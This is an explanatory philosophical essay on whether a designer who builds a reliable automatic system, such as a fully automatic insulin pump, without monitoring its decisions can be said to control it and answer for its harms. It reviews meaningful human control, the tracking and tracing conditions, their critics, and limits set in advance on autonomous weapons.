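# Can someone who designs a reliable system, but does not monitor its decisions, count as controlling it?

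## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers study what a person must do, know or be able to do to count as controlling an automatic machine, and whether that person must then answer for the harm it causes. People usually picture control as steering, where a driver watches the road and corrects the car's course. Many machines now run with nobody in that position, and people disagree about whether the builders of such machines control them.

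An engineer designs an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, who make no insulin of their own and need it for life. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. Every five minutes, the pump reads the wearer's blood sugar from a sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it. The engineer tests the pump well, releases it, and never sees any of its dose decisions. One wearer gets 288 doses a day, or about 105,000 a year, and ten thousand wearers get more than a billion a year. Does the engineer control those doses?

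The example idealizes real devices only slightly. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, a medical review, describes devices that combine a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm, and that commonly adjust the insulin every five minutes. Nearly all of them still need the wearer to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. Researchers are trying to remove that step, and *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* reviews their algorithms. Detecting unannounced meals is one of the hardest parts. The engineer's pump is fully automatic, so it needs no input from the wearer once it is on.

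### Two readings of "control"

On the strict reading, called control by supervision, a person controls a machine only by watching its decisions and being able to approve or stop each one. The engineer does not do this, and so does not control the doses. On the milder reading, called control by design, a person controls a machine by having built it to behave reliably and predictably as intended. If the pump does behave that way, the engineer controls all billion doses, including those delivered while the engineer is asleep.

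Much of the vocabulary comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and demanded such control over every individual attack. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed out that some people took "human control" to mean that an operator monitors the weapon and makes all the critical decisions, while others would argue that good design is enough, provided the weapon works "reliably and predictably". The term "meaningful human control" has since spread to cars, medical robots and software that advises on decisions (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*,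 2024). In all these fields it means the kind of human control over a machine that should keep people morally responsible for what the machine does.

There are two questions about the engineer, and a person could answer yes to one and no to the other. The first is whether control by design is control at all. The second is whether it is enough to make the engineer responsible when a dose does harm.

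No one has to pick a single reading of control. In a 2019 statement on weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed supervision with the ability to intervene, predictability and reliability, and operational constraints as elements of human control. A pump could be predictable and reliable without such supervision.

### Who stands where

The pump has a designer, a deployer and an operator. The designer builds it. The deployer decides where and when to use it, and here is the doctor who judges that this patient should have one. The operator, here the wearer, handles it while it runs. One person can fill all three roles. *Closed-loop therapy*, another medical review, mentions several "do it yourself" insulin systems, and somebody who builds one for personal use does all three jobs.

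A person's relation to the running machine is a separate matter, usually described as being "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two precisely. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the pump waits for the wearer to press "confirm" before each dose, the wearer is in the loop. If it shows the dose for thirty seconds and then delivers it unless the wearer cancels, the wearer is on the loop. If it delivers the dose and the wearer has no chance to stop it, the wearer is out of the loop.

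The labels apply to a particular process rather than to a whole machine. The wearer of an insulin pump that needs meal entries, for example, can be in the loop for mealtime doses and on or out of the loop for the small adjustments between meals.

Control by supervision needs somebody in the loop or on it, but being there does not guarantee control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observe that a person can be present and able to intervene but lack the information, options or psychological capacity to do so properly. Few people would say that a wearer who presses "confirm" 288 times a day, half of those times while half asleep, is supervising, even though the wearer is in the loop in every sense Baum and Laux require.

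Baum and Laux recognise a form of oversight they call anticipatory, in which a person sets limits before the machine runs and does not watch it running. They distinguish this from ordinary design mainly by whether anyone can revise the choice during the machine's working life. An engineer who studies how the pump behaves in use and adjusts its limits is still overseeing it. The engineer in the example also sets limits in advance but never revisits them, and so is only a designer. This is the purest case of control by design, and probably the hardest to defend.

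### Control over what, and by whom

"The engineer controls the doses" can mean at least three things, and a little notation helps to separate them. Let *g* be the record of glucose readings so far, *d* the next dose, and *f* the rule that the engineer wrote to get from one to the other:

*d* = *f*(*g*)

The engineer fixed *f*, the pump's general behaviour. The wearer's body, meals and sleep supply *g*. A particular dose *d*, such as the one at 3:05 on a Tuesday morning, depends on both, and the engineer knows nothing about that morning's readings. The outcome, whether the wearer wakes up well, depends on *d* and also on things no dosing rule settles, such as whether the wearer skipped dinner.

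A person can have control at one of these levels and lack it at the next. Baum and Laux note that limits set in advance affect the decision process, whereas someone who intervenes while the machine runs can change a particular decision. UNIDIR similarly separates decisions from outcomes, since a machine's action may be predictable and its result still surprising, because the result also depends on the surroundings. Some of the disagreement between the two readings may arise because defenders of control by design tend to be thinking of *f*, while their critics tend to be thinking of the dose at 3:05.

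The answer also shifts with the person. Abbink and colleagues list users, developers, non-users and society at large among those whose control over a machine might fail, and each of them has a different grip on the pump:

- The engineer chooses the glucose records used to tune the rule, and can cap the largest dose the pump will ever give. If the records came only from adults, the rule may serve children badly.
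- The doctor can refuse to prescribe the pump to a patient whose condition it does not suit.
- The wearer can keep the sensor in good order, which affects the quality of *g*, and can take the pump off.
- A regulator never touches a pump, but can forbid its sale or restrict it to certain patients.

Each of these is control over some things but not others, so the question "Is the pump under human control?" is incomplete until we specify who controls what.

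### Reliable and predictable

Control by design requires a system that is both reliable and predictable, two properties that people often confuse. Reliability is how rarely a system fails over many uses under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what the system will do in a particular case. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (ICRC, 2019) makes much the same distinction, linking reliability to the likelihood of failure, and predictability to how a weapon functions and the effects of using it.

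Suppose the pump gives a badly wrong dose once in ten million doses, which makes it very reliable. With a billion doses a year, that still means about a hundred bad ones. The engineer can forecast that number fairly well but can't predict which wearer will get a bad dose, or on which night. Now suppose instead that a known fault doubles the dose whenever the clocks change. Anyone who has read the fault report can predict exactly what the pump will do, but it is too unreliable for anyone to wear.

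Predictability also depends on who is predicting. UNIDIR warns that a weapon may surprise a commander in the field even if its programmer can predict its behaviour. Similarly, the engineer, who knows the dosing rule, could predict a dose that surprises the wearer, who does not know the rule.

Engineers who study AI systems use the words differently, which causes some confusion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats predictability as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, and defines it by whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two more parts and explains predictability largely through calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A pump that sounds an alarm whenever its glucose estimate is unreliable would do well on this measure,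 even if no one could have foreseen the alarm.

### Causing, answering, blame and payment

One night the sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin, and the wearer has a seizure. Is the engineer responsible? The word "responsible" also has several meanings.

The engineer's work is among the causes of the harm, but someone can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If this person had no reason to expect an explosion, they may not be to blame for it, even though they helped cause it.

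To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame or resentment. Having to answer for something is a weaker condition, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe as being open to a demand for one's reasons. They leave the question of blame until the answer has turned out to be good or bad. An engineer might offer the justification that the design was right and no better one was available, or the excuse that the design was at fault but nobody could reasonably have known. Either reply, if true, means that the engineer had to answer but is not to blame. Whether a person with no fault at all still has to answer is disputed. Baum and colleagues think so, because the person had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. They are arguing against the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that people answer only for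 what reflects their own judgement.

Being liable to pay is different again, since it can require little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The pump's maker could therefore owe the wearer money even if nobody did anything blameworthy. An engineer who skips an important test but by luck causes no harm can also be blamed without owing anyone compensation.

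"Accountability" is a broader, backward-looking term. People are accountable for an outcome when they are rightly required to explain it and, where due, to accept blame, a penalty or the duty to repair.

### The control condition and the knowledge condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out two conditions that philosophers usually say a person must meet to deserve praise or blame for an action. The control condition is that the person acted with enough freedom or control. The knowledge (or "epistemic") condition is that the person was aware enough of what they were doing. Most philosophers treat the conditions as separate, although some count knowledge as part of control.

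In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall. This starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be blameworthy. But if his ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he works at the gym and threw away the instructions unread, then on the usual view he may be to blame for the fall because of that earlier carelessness. An engineer who never checked how the sensor behaves when the wearer sleeps on it could be in the same position.

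The control condition is awkward to apply to the engineer because it concerns a person's own actions. The engineer clearly controlled the design, testing and release of the pump, but the pump itself gave the doses later. Control by supervision requires control at the time of the dose, while control by design allows the engineer's earlier control to extend to the doses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for this, which they call tracking and tracing. If the engineer's control does not extend to the doses, and nobody else meets the conditions either, the seizure falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but no one qualifies.

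The knowledge condition also raises the question of how much the engineer must have foreseen. Philosophers disagree even in John's case. Some hold that he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, and others that he need only have believed that someone might get hurt. Many state the requirement in terms of what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they thought of it. The engineer with the one-in-ten-million pump correctly believes that some wearers will be harmed this year, which is general foresight. To foresee a specific harm, such as a seizure after a false high reading, the engineer would need tests that show how the bad doses come about as well as how often they occur.

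## Philosophical theory: control without supervision as tracking and tracing

Anyone who believes in control by design has to explain how the engineer's control over the design can extend to the doses the pump gives later. In one influential explanation, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took a theory of how people control their own actions and extended it to machines.

### Guidance control

They started from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions result from an unbroken chain of earlier causes. They focus on the process that led to the action, which they call its mechanism. A person has "guidance control" over an action if the mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

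A responsive mechanism lets the person recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on them in at least some. People with severe agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help, and that helping would be right and fairly safe, but still be unable to go out. Their mechanism would keep them indoors even if the reason to leave were very strong. We judge responsiveness by asking what would happen in other circumstances, but it is a property of the mechanism the person actually has, just as fragility is a property of a glass that nobody has dropped.

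A mechanism is a person's own if the person has taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects. Brainwashed people can fail to meet this condition even if they respond to reasons, because someone else implanted the mechanism in them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the coin is random and can't blame it for the result. The coin resembles the pump because it is a very simple decision-making device outside anyone's head. The example also hints at a difficulty, since the person is responsible because they decided to toss the coin, even though how it lands doesn't respond to reasons.

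### From a mind to a machine

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person. Some philosophers of mind argue that human thinking extends into the tools people use, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea to treat an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. The pump's dosing rule is then part of the mechanism that connects the decisions of the engineer, doctor and wearer to the insulin in the wearer's body. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition.

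A lot depends on treating the pump as part of how the engineer acts, and someone who thinks of it as a product the engineer once made, like a chair, will not agree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that compatibilists do not base responsibility on a power that only humans have, so they need not think that handing a decision to a machine ends human responsibility. That removes an obstacle, but it does not show that the pump belongs to the engineer's mechanism any more than to the wearer's.

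They also present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control. A system that fails either one is not under such control, though strictly speaking, passing both does not prove that it is.

### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Suppose you are watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and you go to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC fills the gap with last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving at match point, and switch off, convinced that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know that he had won. For knowledge of a proposition P, Nozick requires a true belief that also passes two tests:

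- If P were not the case, the person would not believe P.
- If P were the case, the person would believe P.

Your belief fails the first test, because you would have believed Federer had won even if he had lost.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same tests to what a machine does. If R is a reason that calls for an action A, their condition comes to roughly this:

- If R held, the system would do A.
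- If R did not hold, the system would not do A, unless something else called for it.

For the pump, R might be that the wearer's blood sugar is falling dangerously, and A that the pump stops the insulin. The system has to respond both to the facts, such as the wearer's blood sugar, and to the moral reasons that relevant people have in light of those facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect systems that work by probabilities, and say that in practice people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

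They illustrate the condition with a classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well on new pictures, but it was relying on snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs had and the husky photographs did not.

| Picture | Classifier's label | Correct? | How common in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Wolf | Yes | Common |
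| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes | Common |
| Husky on snow | Wolf | No | Rare or absent |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No | Rare |

Suppose that 98 in every 100 pictures in the collection fall into the top two rows. The classifier scores 98%, but at a sled-dog kennel in winter it would label nearly every dog a wolf. It fails the conditionals for both the collection and the kennel, because in either case it would mislabel a husky on snow. It scores well on the collection because few of those pictures are of the kinds it gets wrong.

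On this theory, reliability and predictability together are not enough for control. The classifier is reliable under the stated conditions, and anyone who has found out about the snow can predict its answers, but it does not track the difference between wolves and huskies. A defender of control by design could reply that the system must also work "as intended", and that the designer intended it to sort animals, not backgrounds. But then the designer has to check how the system gets its answers as well as how often they are right.

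A pump could have the same fault. Suppose the engineer used a learning algorithm to fit the dosing rule to records from people who slept at night. The fitted rule holds back insulin between midnight and six, because those people ate nothing then. The pump would do well in a trial on similar people, but a nurse who works nights and eats at two in the morning would get too little insulin, because the rule sets the dose by time of day rather than by meals.

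The engineer could fix the rule, or the doctor could avoid prescribing this pump to night workers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane, where it would never meet them.

They deliberately leave open whose reasons the system must track. The reasons may be those of designers, programmers or legislators, and the system need not always do what its operator wants. A self-driving car should obey the traffic laws and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's eccentric reading of them. Likewise, a pump that blocks a wearer's request for five times the safe dose still tracks the reasons of the engineer and the regulator.

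The reasons can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They count the weapon as under the commander's control because it responds to what the commander wants it to respond to.

### Tracing

When a drunk driver causes a crash, the driver may be unable to respond to reasons. We blame the driver anyway, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers say the responsibility "traces back" to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

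In the ordinary drunk driver case, the choice and the crash belong to the same person. With machines there may be several people, and a device between them and the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system meets two requirements:

- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
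- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them, or react morally in other ways, because of those effects.

The same person must meet both. If *U*(*x*) means that person *x* meets (a), and *M*(*x*) that *x* meets (b), the condition is

∃*x* (*U*(*x*) ∧ *M*(*x*)),

which reads "there is someone who meets both". It is not enough that one person meets (a) and another meets (b).

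Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will handle the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Together, the two groups have the knowledge and sense of responsibility that control requires, but no one has both, so no one is in control. Harm from such a weapon may fall into a responsibility gap.

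The example does not fit the wording of the condition very well. The programmers do not feel responsible, but they are surely in a position to understand that people might blame them. If being in that position is enough, the programmers meet both parts of the condition and there is no gap. If they must actually accept responsibility, engineers could lose control of their machines, and so escape blame, just by not caring about them, which would be strange. One could reply that such engineers do lose control but are at fault for losing it, much as the drunk driver is.

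The comparison with the drunk driver is also limited, because the driver did something wrong earlier and an engineer who designs a good pump and goes home has not. On its own, tracing a bad dose back to the engineer shows at most that someone can answer for the dose, not that the engineer is to blame for it.

Tracing gives designers duties of their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who should check in advance that the cockpit will let them take any action they may need to, such as overruling the collision-avoidance system. If a pilot skips the check and then cannot take a necessary action, responsibility traces back to that omission. But no pilot can inspect everything, and if an engineer or a mechanic failed to do their part, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers must also make it reasonably easy for users to make these checks. A pump maker who conceals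 what the pump does when it loses the sensor signal has failed in this duty even if no wearer has been harmed.

The theory does not require the person in control to be close to the effects in space or time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree on this with the military lawyer Roorda, who thinks proper targeting procedures can keep an unsupervised weapon under control. But the two philosophers doubt that procedures alone give commanders enough understanding.

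### The engineer before and after leaving the firm

While the engineer works at the firm, the pump could meet both conditions, neither of which requires the engineer to have seen any of its doses. The pump would track the wearer's blood sugar by cutting the dose when it fell, provided that the sensor was accurate. If the sensor read too high, the pump would respond to the reading instead of the blood, much as the classifier responded to the snow in the wolf photographs. If such faults are rare, the pump may still be responsive enough, although someone has to justify that threshold. The tracing condition could be met because the engineer knows the dosing rule and the test results, and expects complaints if wearers come to harm.

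If the engineer leaves the company and the pumps keep running, tracking is unaffected as long as the dosing rule, the sensors and the wearers stay the same. Whether tracing still holds is less clear. The condition covers people in the design history of a system, so an engineer who has left but still understands the pump seems to qualify. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that there are people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. A former employee can warn people but cannot recall the pumps or change the software.

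Suppose that a year later the firm switches to a cheaper sensor, whose readings drift. The former engineer does not know this, so they no longer understand the pump the firm sells. The manager who bought the sensors knows that the firm must answer for its pumps, but has never studied the dosing rule. As in the case of the programmers and commanders, nobody is in control of the pump, although the engineer's rule still calculates every dose. It seems fair to say that the engineer stays answerable for the design as it was when they left, but does not control how the firm later changes it.

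### Which reasons must the machine track?

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

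Veluwenkamp thinks it is a mistake to treat reasons as intentions or plans, as several writers on meaningful human control do, because intentions and plans are close to motivating reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If Fischer and Ravizza are right that the addict lacks control, they must mean normative reasons, and a theory built on theirs has to use the term in the same sense.

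Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that a certain blood sugar target is safe in pregnancy, and the pump keeps exactly to that target. The pump does what the engineer intended, but it does not respond to the facts that count against the target, so on Veluwenkamp's reading it fails the tracking condition. This is a problem for control by design, because a system can behave as its designer intended even when the designer is wrong.

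His reading also has awkward results. The commander who ordered the unlawful attack presumably had no good reason for it, so if tracking requires good reasons, the weapon fails the condition even though the commander is obviously guilty. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not at all clear that the car should refuse.

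Veluwenkamp also questions whether tracking can identify who is responsible when a machine does harm. Some defenders of the theory try to identify the responsible person by asking whose reasons the machine tracks, which works only if reasons belong to particular people. According to classical utilitarianism and many related theories, moral reasons are "agent-neutral", meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The reason to prevent a seizure is then equally a reason for the engineer, the doctor and the wearer. A pump that responds to it tracks the reasons of all three, so we can't use tracking to determine which of them is responsible.

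He sees three possible responses. Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would have to reject many moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, which he prefers. The pump would still have to respond to good reasons, but the engineer would be responsible because of what they understood about the pump and their own role. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, there is a real worry about any version of the theory that bases responsibility on tracking alone.

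### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski raises a different problem. The relevant reasons, once weighed, often do not favour one best action, though the tracking condition seems to assume that they do. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which somebody must choose between careers in law and as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and they are not equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but for most people it would not.

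The pump's target is a similar case. A lower target reduces the long-term damage from high blood sugar but makes dangerous lows more likely. Doctors can rule out targets that are plainly too high or too low, but the reasons may not favour any one of the rest. It is then unclear what the pump would have to do to track the reasons correctly.

Kozlovski examines a proposal to order reasons on a "proximity scale". Proximal reasons, such as wanting to steer right, are close to what the machine is doing, while distal ones, such as wanting to get home safely, are further removed from it. A simple rule would have the car follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In an example he discusses, Lucy wants to drive her automated car by hand, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over again because her wish to steer now conflicts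 with safety.

Kozlovski replies that the rule requires a measure for comparing reasons, and that many choices have no such measure. He imagines an officer who must decide whether to negotiate with mutinous soldiers or punish them. Software could give each consideration a number and calculate an answer, but he thinks the numbers would make the decision look more precise than it is. In engineering, Suryana (2026) holds in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. If Kozlovski is right, quantifying some of those reasons would distort them.

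Tracing is also weaker, at least where someone must defend a machine's recommendation. If an AI system recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons for choosing another were equally respectable, the doctor may be able to confirm that the system used no bad reasons. But to answer for the choice, the doctor would also need to know how the system weighed one patient's claims against the other's.

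Kozlovski suggests that systems could detect such cases and pass them to a person, or that designers could build in a method for settling them. Otherwise, he thinks, defenders may need a version of the theory that relies less on reasons. Building in a method works quite well for the pump. The engineer can choose a target, write down that it accepts slightly higher average blood sugar in exchange for fewer lows, and defend that choice later. The pump then has a definite target, and the choice is clearly the engineer's. It is worse if a learning algorithm settled the balance and nobody noticed, because then no person made the choice.

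### The thermostat objection

Wood (2026) argues that the tracking condition is too demanding. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and it turns the heating and cooling on and off to keep the room at that temperature. He clearly controls the thermostat. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and could fall ill in a cold room. Wood then has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason. It would be odd to conclude that the thermostat was out of his control.

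Wood answers the objection that a thermostat is too simple to count by describing a "smart" one. It estimates how warm he feels, improves its estimates by machine learning, and adjusts the room so that it always feels like 72°F to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and his colleague suffers. Wood says the thermostat was under meaningful human control, even if he could change the settings only in the early morning. In his view, he just failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

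Wood's other example is a person who fires a gun blindly into the air. This person does not control where each bullet lands, but does control the gun, and is using it with gross negligence. Wood argues that if control required a machine to respond to everything that matters morally, a gust of wind would be enough to destroy control over a weapon. These objections are part of a larger argument that limits set in advance can keep unsupervised weapons under control.

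Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their theory allows a system to miss some relevant moral reasons and still be under control, provided that it tracks the relevant reasons of the people who deploy it. The plain thermostat meets this condition, since Wood wants the room at 72°F and it keeps the room at that temperature. It also differs from the wolf classifier because it actually responds to the temperature, and they use a thermometer themselves to illustrate tracking. This reply accommodates the plain thermostat but makes the condition easier to meet, and a critic may wonder how many machines that do what their owners want would still fail it.

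They could also say that the system includes the person. Kozlovski stresses that "system" in this theory covers a device and the people and institutions around it. Wood is then the part of the system that should have responded to his colleague's illness. But he forgot, so the system as a whole did not respond, and the theory seems to imply that it was out of control that day, which Wood would deny.

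Or they could insist that meaningful human control is a technical term, and that Wood's intuitions may concern control only in the ordinary sense. They compare machines that fail to track reasons to people acting under the influence of powerful drugs, who cause their own movements but lack the rational control that responsibility requires. But Wood also seems responsible for his colleague's illness. If he is, someone can be responsible for what a machine does even when the machine did not respond to the reason that mattered. This fits Veluwenkamp's proposal to use tracing to decide who is responsible, since Wood knew what his thermostat did and knew that people could blame him for the result.

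Wood controls the setting and the person with the gun controls the firing, but neither controls every consequence. Similarly, the engineer controls the dosing rule *f* without choosing the dose at 3:05.

### Turning the theory into engineering

An engineer who wants to satisfy these conditions needs more definite instructions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers at Delft, tried to supply them. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes four properties that a system should have, and discusses how they apply to automated vehicles and to software that screens job applicants. The group arrived at these properties by discussing what would make tracking and tracing possible, not by experiment.

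- The system has a "moral operational design domain", an explicit statement of the situations in which it can work and those in which it ought to. A hammer can injure a person, but ought to be used for nails. For the pump, the statement might exclude pregnant wearers until there is evidence that the dosing rule is safe for them.
- People and machine have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. A wearer who thinks the pump can detect exercise, when it cannot, is at risk even if the pump has no fault.
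- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority.
- Explicit links connect what the system does with human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

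The rule about ability and authority amounts to

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

On this view, the engineer who has left could bear responsibility for choosing the dosing rule, having had the authority to choose it during the design work. But because the engineer has no authority over the pumps today, they should bear no responsibility for failing to repair or recall them. That duty must pass to someone else at the firm, who needs the knowledge and the power to carry it out.

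Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that their explicit links may require more than the original tracing condition. People would have to record the relevant decisions about design, use and policy. At the pump firm, such a record would show who chose the largest permitted dose and on what evidence. The record would still exist after the engineer left, but a successor would have to read it and take over the responsibility.

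Much of the research applying the theory is on automated driving. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) argue that drivers, occupants, vehicle designers and governments must all contribute to that control. *CARE Drive* (2026) addresses tracking directly, with a framework for testing whether driving models that process images and language respond to human reasons. Such tests could reveal a driving model that relies on incidental features of a scene instead.

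Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, adds an account of what designers can do after release. He calls drivers and other users "proximal" because they are close to the running machine, and designers, regulators and society "distal". The distal group can still exert control through what he calls "distal updating", which means changing the software, the rules or user training once they see how the machine performs. He also adds redundancy, which he says the original theory lacked, in the form of backups that take over when something fails. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, call for continuous assessment of drivers and vehicles, safety certificates that change over time, and closer communication between regulators and manufacturers.

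In these proposals, designers have a larger role than in control by supervision, but they keep learning from the machine's performance, as in the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux describe. The engineer who releases the pump and never looks at it again has to rely entirely on having understood it well enough beforehand.

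## Arguments from ordinary tools and from limits set in advance

People who use ordinary tools often have to rely on what they worked out beforehand, as the engineer does. A soldier cannot steer a grenade after throwing it, and a gun crew cannot call back a shell, but few people would say that they have no control over their weapons. Wood uses examples like these to argue that people can control weapons they do not supervise. In outline, the argument is:

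1. People control grenades, artillery and "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch, although they cannot direct these weapons all the way to the target.
2. So a gap in time or distance between a person's last decision and its effect does not by itself remove control.
3. What gives people control in these cases is what they decide before release, such as which weapon to use, where and when, together with knowing what it is likely to do.
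4. People can make the same kinds of decision before they release an autonomous machine.
5. So people can control an autonomous machine without supervising it.

One could object to step 1 by saying that the soldier controls the throw, not the grenade. This is partly a dispute about words, and the soldier would still be accountable for throwing it. Step 4 is more doubtful. A gun crew usually fires at a target that a person has picked, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target and the weapon's sensors determine which one it hits. Wood therefore has to show that limits set in advance can make up for this difference.

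### Limits on hardware, place, time and targets

Wood discusses weapons that operate without a human in the loop after launch. He assumes that the people using them act in good faith and try to obey the law.

Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon without a visible-light camera cannot pick out people by race. A timer can switch a weapon off an hour after launch, barring a malfunction.

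Users can also limit where and when a weapon operates. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can reliably distinguish tanks from cars, but it cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. Wood thinks a commander could still use it by keeping it away from building sites and farmland, or by launching it at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers almost certainly are not.

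Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can achieve. Let *b* mean that the weapon comes across a bulldozer, and *s* that it fires at one. Then

P(*b* and *s*) = P(*b*) × P(*s* | *b*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon fires at 80% of the bulldozers it meets. Near a building site, where it has a 50% chance of meeting one, the risk that it fires at a bulldozer is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. On empty ground at night, where that chance is 0.1%, the risk is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. In this example, the commander makes the weapon 500 times safer by choosing the empty ground, without changing anything inside the weapon. To get the same risk near the building site, the engineer would have to build a weapon that fired at only 0.16% of the bulldozers it met.

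Users can also set what the weapon treats as a target. They can require several sensors to agree before it fires, set a minimum confidence level, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike. On soft ground, where a passing tank causes little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor because the weapon would hardly ever fire with it on. With stricter settings, the weapon hits fewer bulldozers by mistake but lets more tanks escape, and the user has to choose between these errors in advance.

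Wood claims that each limit narrows what the machine can do and so brings its behavior closer to what its user wants. He accepts that civilians may still die. He also requires competence, meaning that someone who launches a machine controls it only if they know it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do.

### Who makes the rules, and when

Sean Welsh, in The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* (2016), distinguishes two places where people might have control: the policy loop, where somebody defines the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, where the weapon applies them to a particular target. The Patriot anti-missile system selects targets by rules that people wrote, but fires only after a person presses a button. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can fire by itself unless someone presses an abort button. A mine explodes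 with nobody in the firing loop, although people decided what would set it off. People are in the policy loop in all three cases. Welsh wants to ban machines that would remove people from that loop by working out for themselves whom to fight and where.

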